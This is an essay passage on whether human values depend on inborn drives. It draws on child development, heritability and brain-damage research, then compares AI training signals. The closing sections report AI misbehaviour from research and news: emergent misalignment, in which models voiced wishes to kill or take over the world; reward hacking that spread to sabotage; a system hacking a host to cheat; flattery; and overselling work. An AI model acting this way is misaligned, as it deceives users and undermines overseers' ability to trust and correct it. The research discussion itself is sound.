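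*A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Foster Care and Institutional Care for Children* describes how the Bucharest researchers avoided this problem by assigning children at random. They examined all 187 children under 31 months old in the city's six institutions for young children and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes. They then drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 of the remaining 136 to foster families and 68 to continue with their usual care. Another 72 Bucharest children who had never lived in an institution served as a comparison. Foster care hardly existed in the city, so the project created 56 foster homes. Its social workers encouraged foster parents to treat the children as members of the family.

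The researchers interviewed carers about two kinds of problem. Some children were withdrawn. They preferred no particular adult, did not seek comfort when upset, and did not respond when someone offered it. Others were indiscriminately friendly and might walk off with a stranger. Higher scores in the table mean more signs of the problem.

| Problem and group | Start of trial | 42 months old | 8 years old |
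|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn (0–10), usual care | 2.71 | 2.08 | 1.52 |
| Withdrawn, foster care | 2.39 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Withdrawn, never in an institution | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Indiscriminate (0–6), usual care | 2.56 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Indiscriminate, foster care | 2.61 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| Indiscriminate, never in an institution | 1.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Withdrawal faded quickly in foster care. At 42 and 54 months, the foster children scored about the same as children who had never lived in an institution, though a small difference reappeared at age eight. Indiscriminate friendliness was more persistent. The foster children showed fewer signs of it than the usual-care group from 42 months onwards, but they showed more than the children from ordinary families at every age after the trial began.

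Children who were placed with a family after their second birthday recovered from withdrawal as well as those placed earlier. Earlier placement led to fewer signs of indiscriminate friendliness at 30 and 54 months, but not at 42 months or eight years.

The researchers also observed attachment directly. In the Strange Situation, a carer briefly leaves a child in an unfamiliar room, and observers watch how the child behaves when the carer returns. A securely attached child typically goes to the carer for comfort and then settles. McLaughlin, Zeanah and colleagues report in *Attachment security as a mechanism linking foster care placement* that at 42 months, 31 of 64 children in foster care were securely attached, compared with 10 of 62 in usual care. Most of the difference was among girls, of whom 63 percent were securely attached in foster care and 12 percent in usual care. Among boys the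 figures were 35 and 21 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although boys in foster care did score higher on a finer scale of security. McLaughlin and colleagues found no difference in the care that boys and girls received and could not explain the gap between them. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a systematic review, reports that secure attachment was also more common among the Bucharest children who entered foster care before 24 months.

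An inborn disposition to become attached is not enough, because many of these children had formed no proper attachment until someone gave them steady care. Harlow's monkeys likewise needed responsive companions as well as something soft to hold. But the children's disposition had not disappeared. The average foster child was almost two when placed with a family, and many then became attached to people they had never met. This should have been much harder if children could form attachments only during a brief period, as goslings do when they imprint. The trial cannot show what happens to children placed in the first months of life, since none was younger than six months at the start.

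These figures may understate the effect of family care. By 54 months, 27 of the 68 usual-care children had left their institutions for adoptive, biological or government foster families, but the researchers still counted them in the usual-care group. The case is also more complicated than the table of cases implies, because institutional life had held back the children's thinking. Children with lower mental scores at the start tended to show more signs of indiscriminate friendliness, whichever group they were in.

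By adolescence, the foster and usual-care groups differed little. Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, asked the Bucharest participants at about 16 to make up stories from prompt words, such as one about a math test that had gone badly. Judges scored each story from 1 to 7 according to how far a parent or friend noticed the trouble and helped. The foster group averaged 3.79 and the usual-care group 3.60, not a significant difference. Those who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15. The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted the scores better than care before age five did, although all the links were weak. These young people's expectations of others seem to have kept changing with the care they received, as they should if the learned part of attachment continues to update.

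### Children with little guilt or concern

Neglect can also affect whether children care about others. Psychologists use the term *callous-unemotional traits* for a lack of guilt, little concern for other people's feelings and shallow emotion. The review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that Humphreys and colleagues measured these traits in the Bucharest children at age 12. Children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely as foster children to score above the cut-off for a high level, but average scores did not differ significantly, so the result depends on the choice of cut-off. The effect was stronger in boys, for whom it seemed to be explained by how well carers had responded to their distress at 42 months, and not by how warm the carers were.

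Most children with high levels of these traits did not grow up in institutions, and many understand other people well enough. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism. The boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less than other boys about victims of aggression, though they could work out what others were thinking. The autistic boys had more trouble with this but cared as much as other boys. This is close to what the objection predicts, since concern for others can be weak while the relevant concepts are intact.

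Whether the weak concern is inborn is harder to establish. Most of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people, so greater similarity between identical twins suggests a genetic influence. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is:

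h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. If these were 0.75 and 0.40, heritability would be 0.70.

In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) studied 8,958 pairs of British twins. Mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional traits at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Heritability was 76.5 percent for the children's starting level but only 43.6 percent for how the traits then changed. On these figures, more than half of the differences in how children changed came from something other than genes.

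Other heritability estimates vary. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* cites research on seven-year-olds in which heritability was 81 percent for antisocial behaviour with callous-unemotional traits and 30 percent without them, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct*, another review, includes an analysis of twins aged 7 to 12 in which genes accounted for 78 percent of the variation in boys and none in girls. In girls, the home and other surroundings that twins share accounted for 75 percent.

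Twin estimates also assume that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect the trait. Viding, Price and colleagues avoided this assumption in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (2013) by comparing the DNA of unrelated children. They found a heritability near zero, although twin analysis of the same sample gave the usual high figure. The DNA method detects only the additive effects of common genetic variants, so rare variants or interactions between genes could explain the gap, but the twin figure may also be too high.

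Callous–unemotional traits may not have a single cause. Some researchers think that children who are callous but not anxious are that way mainly because of their genes, while anxious children become callous to cope with maltreatment. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) note in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* that few researchers had tested this directly. A callous child who is anxious might have ordinary inborn drives but have learned that showing concern is dangerous.

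Even a reliable figure would not identify the circuit. Genes might weaken the displeasure a child feels at another's pain, which would be a difference in the steering system. They might also make the child look less at people's faces, giving it fewer chances to connect a face with a feeling.

### Drugs that change what people want

When a drug alters someone's drives, their behavior before and after is easier to compare. In Parkinson's disease, brain cells that produce dopamine die, which makes movement slow and stiff. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. These receptors are also part of the brain's reward pathways, and some patients who take the drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) attributes this to the drugs' effect on those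 pathways. *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* describes patients who pursue such rewards without considering the possible harm.

*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of impulse control disorders in 15.4 percent of 253 Parkinson's patients in Luxembourg who were taking dopamine agonists, and in 6.9 percent of 217 who were not. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those taking the drugs. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found such disorders in 12.7 percent of 613 patients and 1.6 percent of 179 people without Parkinson's. The patients' risk rose with their dose of dopamine agonists.

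Other estimates differ widely, partly because researchers define and measure the problem differently. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from 2.6 to 34.8 percent of patients. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45 percent reported at least one such behaviour, including binge eating (23.2 percent), compulsive shopping (15.1 percent), hypersexuality (11.7 percent) and pathological gambling (4.2 percent). The survey also counted excessive devotion to hobbies, which helps explain the high total.

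Researchers did not randomly assign the drugs in any of these studies. The Spanish patients with these problems were more likely to have a history of them and to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill, so the drugs may bring out an existing tendency. But the risk rose with dose, so personality is unlikely to explain everything. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were also less common in patients who had stopped taking the drugs than in those still taking them.

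A patient does not need any new belief about casinos for this to happen. One possible reason is that the drugs weaken learning from losses. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off medication did the opposite. The learning rule used earlier for milk can show what this might do to a gambler. Suppose a bet pays 1 with a probability of 0.4 and costs 1 with a probability of 0.6, so that it loses 0.2 on average. With the same learning rate for wins and losses, the bet's learned value settles around −0.2 and the gambler loses interest. If the learning rate is 0.2 after a win but only 0.05 after a loss, the value settles where the average pull from wins and losses is equal:

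0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − V) = 0.6 × 0.05 × (1 + V)

This gives a V of about 0.45, so the bet has become attractive even though the odds are the same and the gambler may be able to state them.

The drugs could also work more directly by making everything that signals a reward more tempting. This would resemble a rise in κ in Robinson and Berridge's formula, except that salt shortage made only the salt lever attractive. Under either explanation, reward signals change what a person pursues but leave their knowledge much the same. Much of the drugs' effect is in the striatum, which Byrnes assigns to the learning system, so they may distort the steering system's signals where the brain learns from them rather than change the inborn rule that calculates reward.

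The drug may not have changed the patient's values. Someone who gambles away the family savings may still love the family and be horrified by the debt. Psychologists who distinguish wanting from liking would say that the urge to gamble has grown without a matching increase in pleasure. The drug cases are therefore strong evidence about what drives people to act but weaker evidence about what they would say matters to them.

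### Damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy

If inborn drives were enough to produce ordinary concern for others, damage to the cortex should not prevent it. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, helps people connect situations with emotional reactions. In Byrnes's division, it belongs to the learning system.

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered damage in or near this region before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one of them, a woman, when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She later stole, lied, attacked people and showed little concern for her own baby. The other, a man, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months when surgeons removed a tumour. As an adult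 he also stole and lied, ran up debts and neglected his child. Neither expressed remorse. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings had turned out well.

Both scored in the normal range on tests of intelligence, memory and language. On moral problems, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a typical ten-year-old might.

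Anderson and colleagues also gave the two patients a gambling task with four decks of cards. Two decks paid $100 a card but cost $1,250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card but cost $250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy people learn to avoid the losing decks, and their palms begin to sweat slightly before they pick from one. The patients continued to prefer the losing decks and never developed this warning reaction, although their skin reacted normally to a sudden loud noise.

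On Byrnes's model, these patients' steering systems could still respond to a loud noise, but their brains had not learned to trigger a similar reaction at the thought of a bad choice. Working inborn reactions and a good home did not make up for the damage, which broke the link between reward and learned concepts that the model depends on. These cases therefore count against any version of the objection that attributes stable human values to inborn drives alone.

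Two patients are a very small sample, and their injuries were different. One had damage on both sides of the brain and the other only on the right. Later research at Iowa found similar problems, with some variation in severity, in other people with early prefrontal damage, but not in people whose childhood injuries were elsewhere in the brain. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy with psychiatric problems who was born with a malformation of the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

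Young brains can often compensate for injury. Children who lose the whole left side of the cortex at a similar age usually learn to speak, and Anderson and colleagues judged these children's problems to be milder than the social problems of their own two patients. General learning elsewhere in the cortex apparently could not replace this link as easily.

By contrast, people who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still explain social rules and seldom steal or attack people, though they often make disastrous decisions. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes how Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues tested whether the age at injury matters. The researchers gave patients 50 short scenarios and asked whether they would take a certain action in each. In some, the action broke a moral rule for selfish gain,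 such as lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss.

Patients who had suffered the damage before the age of five accepted selfish actions most often, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. Those injured between 30 and 60 rejected such actions about as often as healthy people did. The patients with early damage were willing to lie to protect others from harm, so they seemed to recognize that other people's welfare counts, but they gave it too little weight when it conflicted with their own interests.

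The adult patients had lost much of the connection between their decisions and their emotional reactions, yet they kept simple moral rules they had learned long before. This is a problem for the claim that people must keep relearning their values from inborn drives. Some values may settle during childhood and then last without much correction. However, the evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and these patients' actual decisions are often poor.

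Brain damage in adulthood does change moral judgments in harder cases. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to both sides of the prefrontal cortex. The patients were unusually willing to approve of a harmful act if it produced a greater total benefit. A typical dilemma is whether it is acceptable to smother a crying baby to save a group of people in hiding. Most people feel a strong aversion to the act itself, and the patients may have felt less of it.

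### When dementia removes concepts

The other half of the test requires people who lose concepts. In semantic dementia, the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. A patient may call a goat a dog, later call it an animal, and eventually have no idea what it is. Patients may also forget what a corkscrew is for, so they lose more than words. At first, many can still remember what they did yesterday and find their way around town.

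Behavioural frontotemporal dementia often has nearly the opposite effect early on. Patients can still name things such as a goat or a corkscrew, but they may become cold towards their families, behave rudely without embarrassment, and eat whatever is in front of them. The two diseases therefore allow a rough comparison between losing concepts and losing concern.

Julie Snowden and colleagues made this comparison in Manchester in 2001, using interviews with carers. Patients with the behavioural disease had lost emotions of all kinds and tended to avoid company. In semantic dementia the emotional loss was more selective, affecting fear in particular, and patients were more likely to seek people out. This partly fits the prediction that caring can outlast concepts. But many patients with semantic dementia also become rigid about routines, develop narrow tastes in food and grow less sensitive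 to other people's feelings, especially when the right temporal lobe is badly affected.

These changes are difficult to interpret because the amygdala lies next to the tissue that semantic dementia destroys, and the disease often reaches it. A patient's emotions might therefore change because the disease has damaged emotional circuits, because the patient no longer understands what is going on, or both. For example, a man may upset his wife because he can no longer recognize a frown, even though he still cares about her.

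Much of the early damage in the behavioural disease is in the frontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex that helps track the state of the body, so this disease is not a simple loss of inborn drives either. The damage does sometimes reach the steering system. In 2011 Olivier Piguet and colleagues found that the hypothalamus had shrunk in these patients, and that shrinkage at the back of it was associated with severe changes in eating. Moral judgment changes as well. *Exploring social cognition in patients with apathy following acquired brain damage* cites research by Mendez, Anderson and Shapira in which emotionally blunted patients with frontotemporal dementia gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, as the patients of Koenigs and colleagues did.

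Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) asked which changes make someone seem like a different person. They surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly destroys muscle control. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient was no longer the same person. Across the diseases, changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion were the main predictor of this feeling, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

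However, this evidence shows how relatives judge identity and doesn't directly measure what patients value. Alzheimer's disease also usually impairs memory for events first, so it is an imperfect test of what happens when concepts disappear. In all these diseases, people lose concepts without gaining better ones. Someone who can no longer tell a robin from a thrush faces a different problem from someone who learns physics and has to decide what a robin really is. A lifelong birdwatcher with semantic dementia may still enjoy a walk in the woods with a friend, but will probably stop loving rare birds once all birds look alike.

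### What the heritability of values can show

Values also differ between healthy people, partly for genetic reasons. In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used these genetic differences to challenge shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of human values. They propose that people learn many separate decision-making habits from a few crude inborn rewards, and that these habits make up their values. Miller thinks this understates the influence of genes.

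Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, from metabolism to social attitudes, and found an average heritability of 49 percent. He adds that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too, and that growing up in the same family often explains less than people expect. Heritability can also rise with age, as it does for intelligence, from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped the rest, the influence of genes should fade with age.

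Byrnes accepts the twin evidence but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that if people are born with different reward functions, they will gradually find the ideas and surroundings that suit them. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make her receptive to authoritarian politics. As a sheltered child she never hears the arguments for it, so she does not hold those views. As an adult she hears the arguments and finds them appealing. Her politics would then be partly heritable without any gene for a political opinion, though Byrnes admits he does not know what kind of reward would have this effect.

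This reply works because heritability concerns only the differences between people, not how much of a trait is inborn. Sotala points out that having two feet has a heritability close to zero. Genes build the feet, but nearly everyone has genes for two, and people with fewer have usually had an accident. Similarly, if everyone inherited exactly the same liking for sweetness, its heritability would be zero even though it was completely inborn.

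A heritable trait need not be inborn, either. Playing basketball is probably heritable because height is heritable and tall people are more likely to enjoy the game and succeed at it. Turner makes a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution cannot have built in algebra. Genes presumably affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. Heritable values could arise in the same way, through differences in reward, attention, temperament or learning.

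Turner argues that genes cannot locate learned concepts. Miller replies that they don't need to, because they only have to guide development so that a useful motive reliably appears in a normal environment, just as they guide the growth of a hand without containing a picture of one. Turner agrees that evolution shaped people to avoid death, but wants to know how that motive develops in each child. Miller is right that a motive can appear reliably, but heritability doesn't show whether it develops through an inborn circuit for a particular value or through simpler rewards and a great deal of learning.

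Most twin studies also compare people within one society, so they cannot detect the effect of anything everyone there learns, including much of the society's morality. For example, genes may help explain why one twin pair is more devout than another, but not which god they worship.

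## What AI training has in place of drives, and how well trained values hold

The objection to the developmental existence proof also requires that AI systems have no equivalent of the human fixed evaluator. Current language models go through several kinds of training, each with its own way of scoring the model. These scoring methods differ in what they respond to and in whether they stay the same while the model learns.

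### What scores a language model

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's connections to reduce the loss.

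This rule is a fixed evaluator, but it scores only whether a prediction was right. The model gets the same loss for failing to predict a kind remark as for failing to predict a cruel one. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Nature less than nurture for AIs* argues that if engineers gave an internal hunger signal to an AI trained to predict video, the AI would learn to ignore it, because hunger does not help to predict the next frame.

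In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, using the same loss as before. The developers' values affect which examples they choose, but the model receives only the examples.

Developers then often train the model on people's preferences. People compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it starts with concepts learned in pretraining.

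In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined which words ten leading reward models, some built from Meta's Llama models and others from Google's Gemma models, scored highest as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data, yet the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest and the Llama version forms of "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama group gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships. The difference was moderate, and even the Llama group had more relationship words than achievement words in its top ten. But Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training, and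 it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

A reward model has nothing like the steering system's separate senses, since it can judge a response only through concepts it has learned.

Companies also write down how their models should behave, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A language model can act as a judge and score responses against written principles. The wording does not change as the trained model learns, although companies revise it. The Model Spec "keeps getting updated", according to a lecture at UC San Diego. Even between revisions, the judge has to interpret the wording. If its concept of harm covers injury but not humiliation, it will not lower a response's score for humiliating someone when it applies a rule against harm.

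When a task has a checkable answer, a program can give the reward. It might run the model's code against tests or check its maths answers against an answer key. Such a program is the closest counterpart to a taste circuit, because it works the same way whatever concepts the model has. But it detects only whether the answer passes, so specification gaming is still possible.

Finally, developers often penalize the model for straying too far from an earlier version of itself. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give a standard form of this rule, which amounts to maximizing:

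r − β · D

Here r is the reward, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's responses and the earlier model's, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The optimal new model gives each response its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the earlier model gives an honest answer 90 percent of the time and a flattering one 10 percent of the time, and the reward model gives flattery one extra point. If β is 1, the new model flatters 23 percent of the time. If β is 0.2, it flatters 94 percent of the time. A strong penalty (high β) keeps behaviour close to the earlier model's, whether or not that behaviour was good. The earlier model also keeps its old concepts, so staying close to it doesn't help in situations that only a new ontology can describe.

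| What does the scoring | What it responds to | Fixed or learned | Still acts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human innate drives | Taste, pain, touch and perhaps signs of other people's feelings | Mostly inborn, though their strength varies | Yes, throughout life |
| Text prediction | Whether the predicted token was right | Fixed | No |
| Reward model | Features of responses that people preferred | Learned | No |
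| AI judge with a written constitution | Its own reading of the principles | Text fixed until revised, reading learned | No |
| Automatic checker | Whether an answer passes a test | Fixed for each task | No |
| Penalty for straying | Difference from an earlier model's responses | Fixed copy of a learned model | No |

The training signals from text prediction and automatic checkers are at least as fixed as a taste circuit, but neither responds to whether anyone is hurt. Reward models and AI judges can respond to descriptions of harm, but only through what they have learned about harm. After release, a company usually leaves the model's connections unchanged, so nothing corrects its values until someone trains it again.

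### Values inherited through imitation

Current models usually behave considerately, even though no part of their training detects another person's welfare directly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes this to their imitation of people. When a text continues with the letter "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to produce "a" in the same context. Byrnes thinks nothing like this happens in a human brain. A teenager who watches someone skateboard learns what skateboarders do, but takes it up only if something makes it appealing. The teenager may want a skateboard after seeing an admired friend ride one, but may lose interest after seeing someone they despise do it.

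Byrnes attributes this difference to innate social drives. A language model needs no such drives to imitate people, because pretraining directly trains it to produce what they would write. Human desires and habits "come along for the ride", since they are part of what makes people write as they do. Someone may write a letter to comfort a grieving friend because the friend's sadness is painful to them. A model can learn to write the same letter without any circuit that makes sadness painful.

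Some experimental evidence supports this. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connections) on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent, and adding documents about misaligned AI increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The text a model is trained on can therefore influence how it acts, although these documents described AI systems rather than people.

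Anthropic supports a related idea, the persona selection model. On this view, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet. The assistant's traits then largely determine how the system behaves. Anthropic credits the idea to earlier writers, including Byrnes, so its agreement with him is not independent.

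Byrnes tries to estimate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a post from July 2026 whose title refers to large language models and reinforcement learning. He measures each stage by how much it raises the chance of success:

bits = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

In Byrnes's made-up example, a model with random connections has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a hard problem. Imitation raises this to 0.1 percent, a gain of 322 bits. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then raises it to 90 percent, a gain of only about 10 bits, though this makes a useless model useful. Byrnes also notes that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, whereas he would expect reinforcement learning alone to turn it into gibberish.

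Several commenters doubted that such figures reveal much about values. One said that a model's goals might take up very little information and still matter far more than its store of facts. Another argued that a model's reasoning can be readable while its internal processing is unfamiliar. Byrnes called the first commenter's overall position on alignment very reasonable. He expects further reinforcement learning to dilute the good behaviour that models get from imitation, but said he could not work out from first principles how quickly this would happen.

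In August 2026 Byrnes proposed that each kind of training produces its own kind of misbehaviour. Training a model to imitate people passes on human vices. His example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Training on human approval leads to flattery, for which OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious. Training with automatic checkers produces a model that will do anything to pass, as when an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat. Training on another language model's approval teaches a model to oversell its work and hide problems the judge might miss.

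Byrnes warns that he relies on other people's reports and does not use these models heavily himself. A model also goes through several kinds of training, so it is hard to trace a particular failure to one of them. One commenter suggested looking at tasks where a program and an AI judge both give the reward. If the model learns to satisfy both without doing what the user wanted, its failures may not resemble either of the types Byrnes describes.

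If he is broadly right, a model's considerate behaviour depends on patterns it absorbed during pretraining, and later training can alter them.

### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. When the model was asked about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing like this. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. About 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that they had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions that they had chosen in advance.

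*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. This makes sense if the model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate. Someone who slips flaws into code without telling the user may be untrustworthy in other ways, but writing flawed code for a class exercise doesn't suggest that.

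In the same study, the researchers found a pattern of activity that existed before fine-tuning and was common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model's activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Narrow training may therefore bring out a character that the model could already imitate, which fits Byrnes's account.

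The effect is less universal than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 openly available models. They trained one copy of each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 sentences. For a sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, the secure-code copy of a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described threatening the friend with a gun.

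Schreiber and Goldstein ran each test with two random starting points. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times, and both were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned once. Models that behaved better at the start tended to deteriorate more, though this may partly reflect how readily those models change under any training.

Most of the affected models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in general. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more of what they had learned. Reckless advice is close to what the test measures, however, so some of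 this misalignment was the task the models had learned.

Training a model to game its reward can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who produced broad misalignment by training models on harmless examples of such gaming, although the effect was weak or absent in two smaller models. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effect under conditions closer to commercial training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with rewards on programming tasks that the company actually used. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also sabotaged code and cooperated with malicious users. Later preference training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but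 did not become more widely misaligned.

Tasting milk did not change how much the toddler valued soya, but a neural network uses the same connections to store many things it has learned, so training on code can also change what it writes about friendship. This training doesn't score its answers about friendship, so those changes go uncorrected. By contrast, a programmer who learned to write insecure code would still have innate drives that make it unpleasant to hurt a friend.

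It is unclear how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and that the results depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so widely, and measured misalignment can change considerably with the judge or scoring threshold. That paper also warns that some remedies only hide the problem, which returns in particular contexts.

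### The pull back towards pretraining

Further training sometimes seems to return a model to its earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and tests for it.

The first experiment fine-tuned three Llama models, saving a copy of each after each third of the data. Earlier copies were then trained on the answers of later ones, which moved them forwards, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones, which moved them backwards. The loss was lower for the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For one model, it was 0.167 going back from the last copy to the first and 0.235 going forwards, but some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss might also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict, rather than that the model was being pulled towards them.

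The second experiment is a closer test of whether trained values last. Ji and colleagues trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when the unsafe training began. The decline then slowed. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. In other models, the effect grew with model size and amount of pretraining.

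Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further. In their theory, the amount of data acts as the stiffness:

(amount of pretraining data) × (change in pretrained behaviour) ≈ (amount of alignment data) × (change in aligned behaviour)

Ji and colleagues' derivation implies that if pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, further training would disturb the aligned behaviour 1,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour. The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed. The experiments support the general direction but do not establish this exact ratio, and they did not follow the effect through a model's whole training. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, according to the published version.

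Bhatia and colleagues studied the same stages of training without trying to undo their effects. They asked models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on real conversations with chatbots raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on a different set of examples made it more supportive of immigration instead.

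Preference training usually had less effect, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express much the same values. One method, however, raised support for action on climate change by 27 percentage points. The models' positions moved more when Bhatia and colleagues used preference data with a sharper contrast in values.

The pull that Ji and colleagues describe resembles the human anchor in that it restores earlier behaviour. Unlike hunger and pain, it acts only when someone trains the model again, and it draws the model towards whatever was common in the pretraining text. The online post about *Alignment Pretraining* connects the pull with the case for teaching good behaviour during pretraining, so that a model that reverts does so to something better.

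### Models that carry memory

Many AI agents store past conversations, facts and methods and consult them later, so their behavior can change after release even though the model's connections stay the same. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it *goal drift* when biases build up in such a memory and move the agent away from its original instructions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that reuse a method after the goal it served has changed.

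*Layered Mutability* (2026) tested whether such a change can be undone. The researchers gave two smaller commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, an editable description of themselves. They changed the description, let 50 items accumulate in memory and then restored the original. Restoring it reduced the difference in wording between the models' answers and their original answers by only about 2 percent. A measure of meaning gave similar results. Neither measure is specific to values, and the models may simply have copied items from the altered period, which were still in memory.

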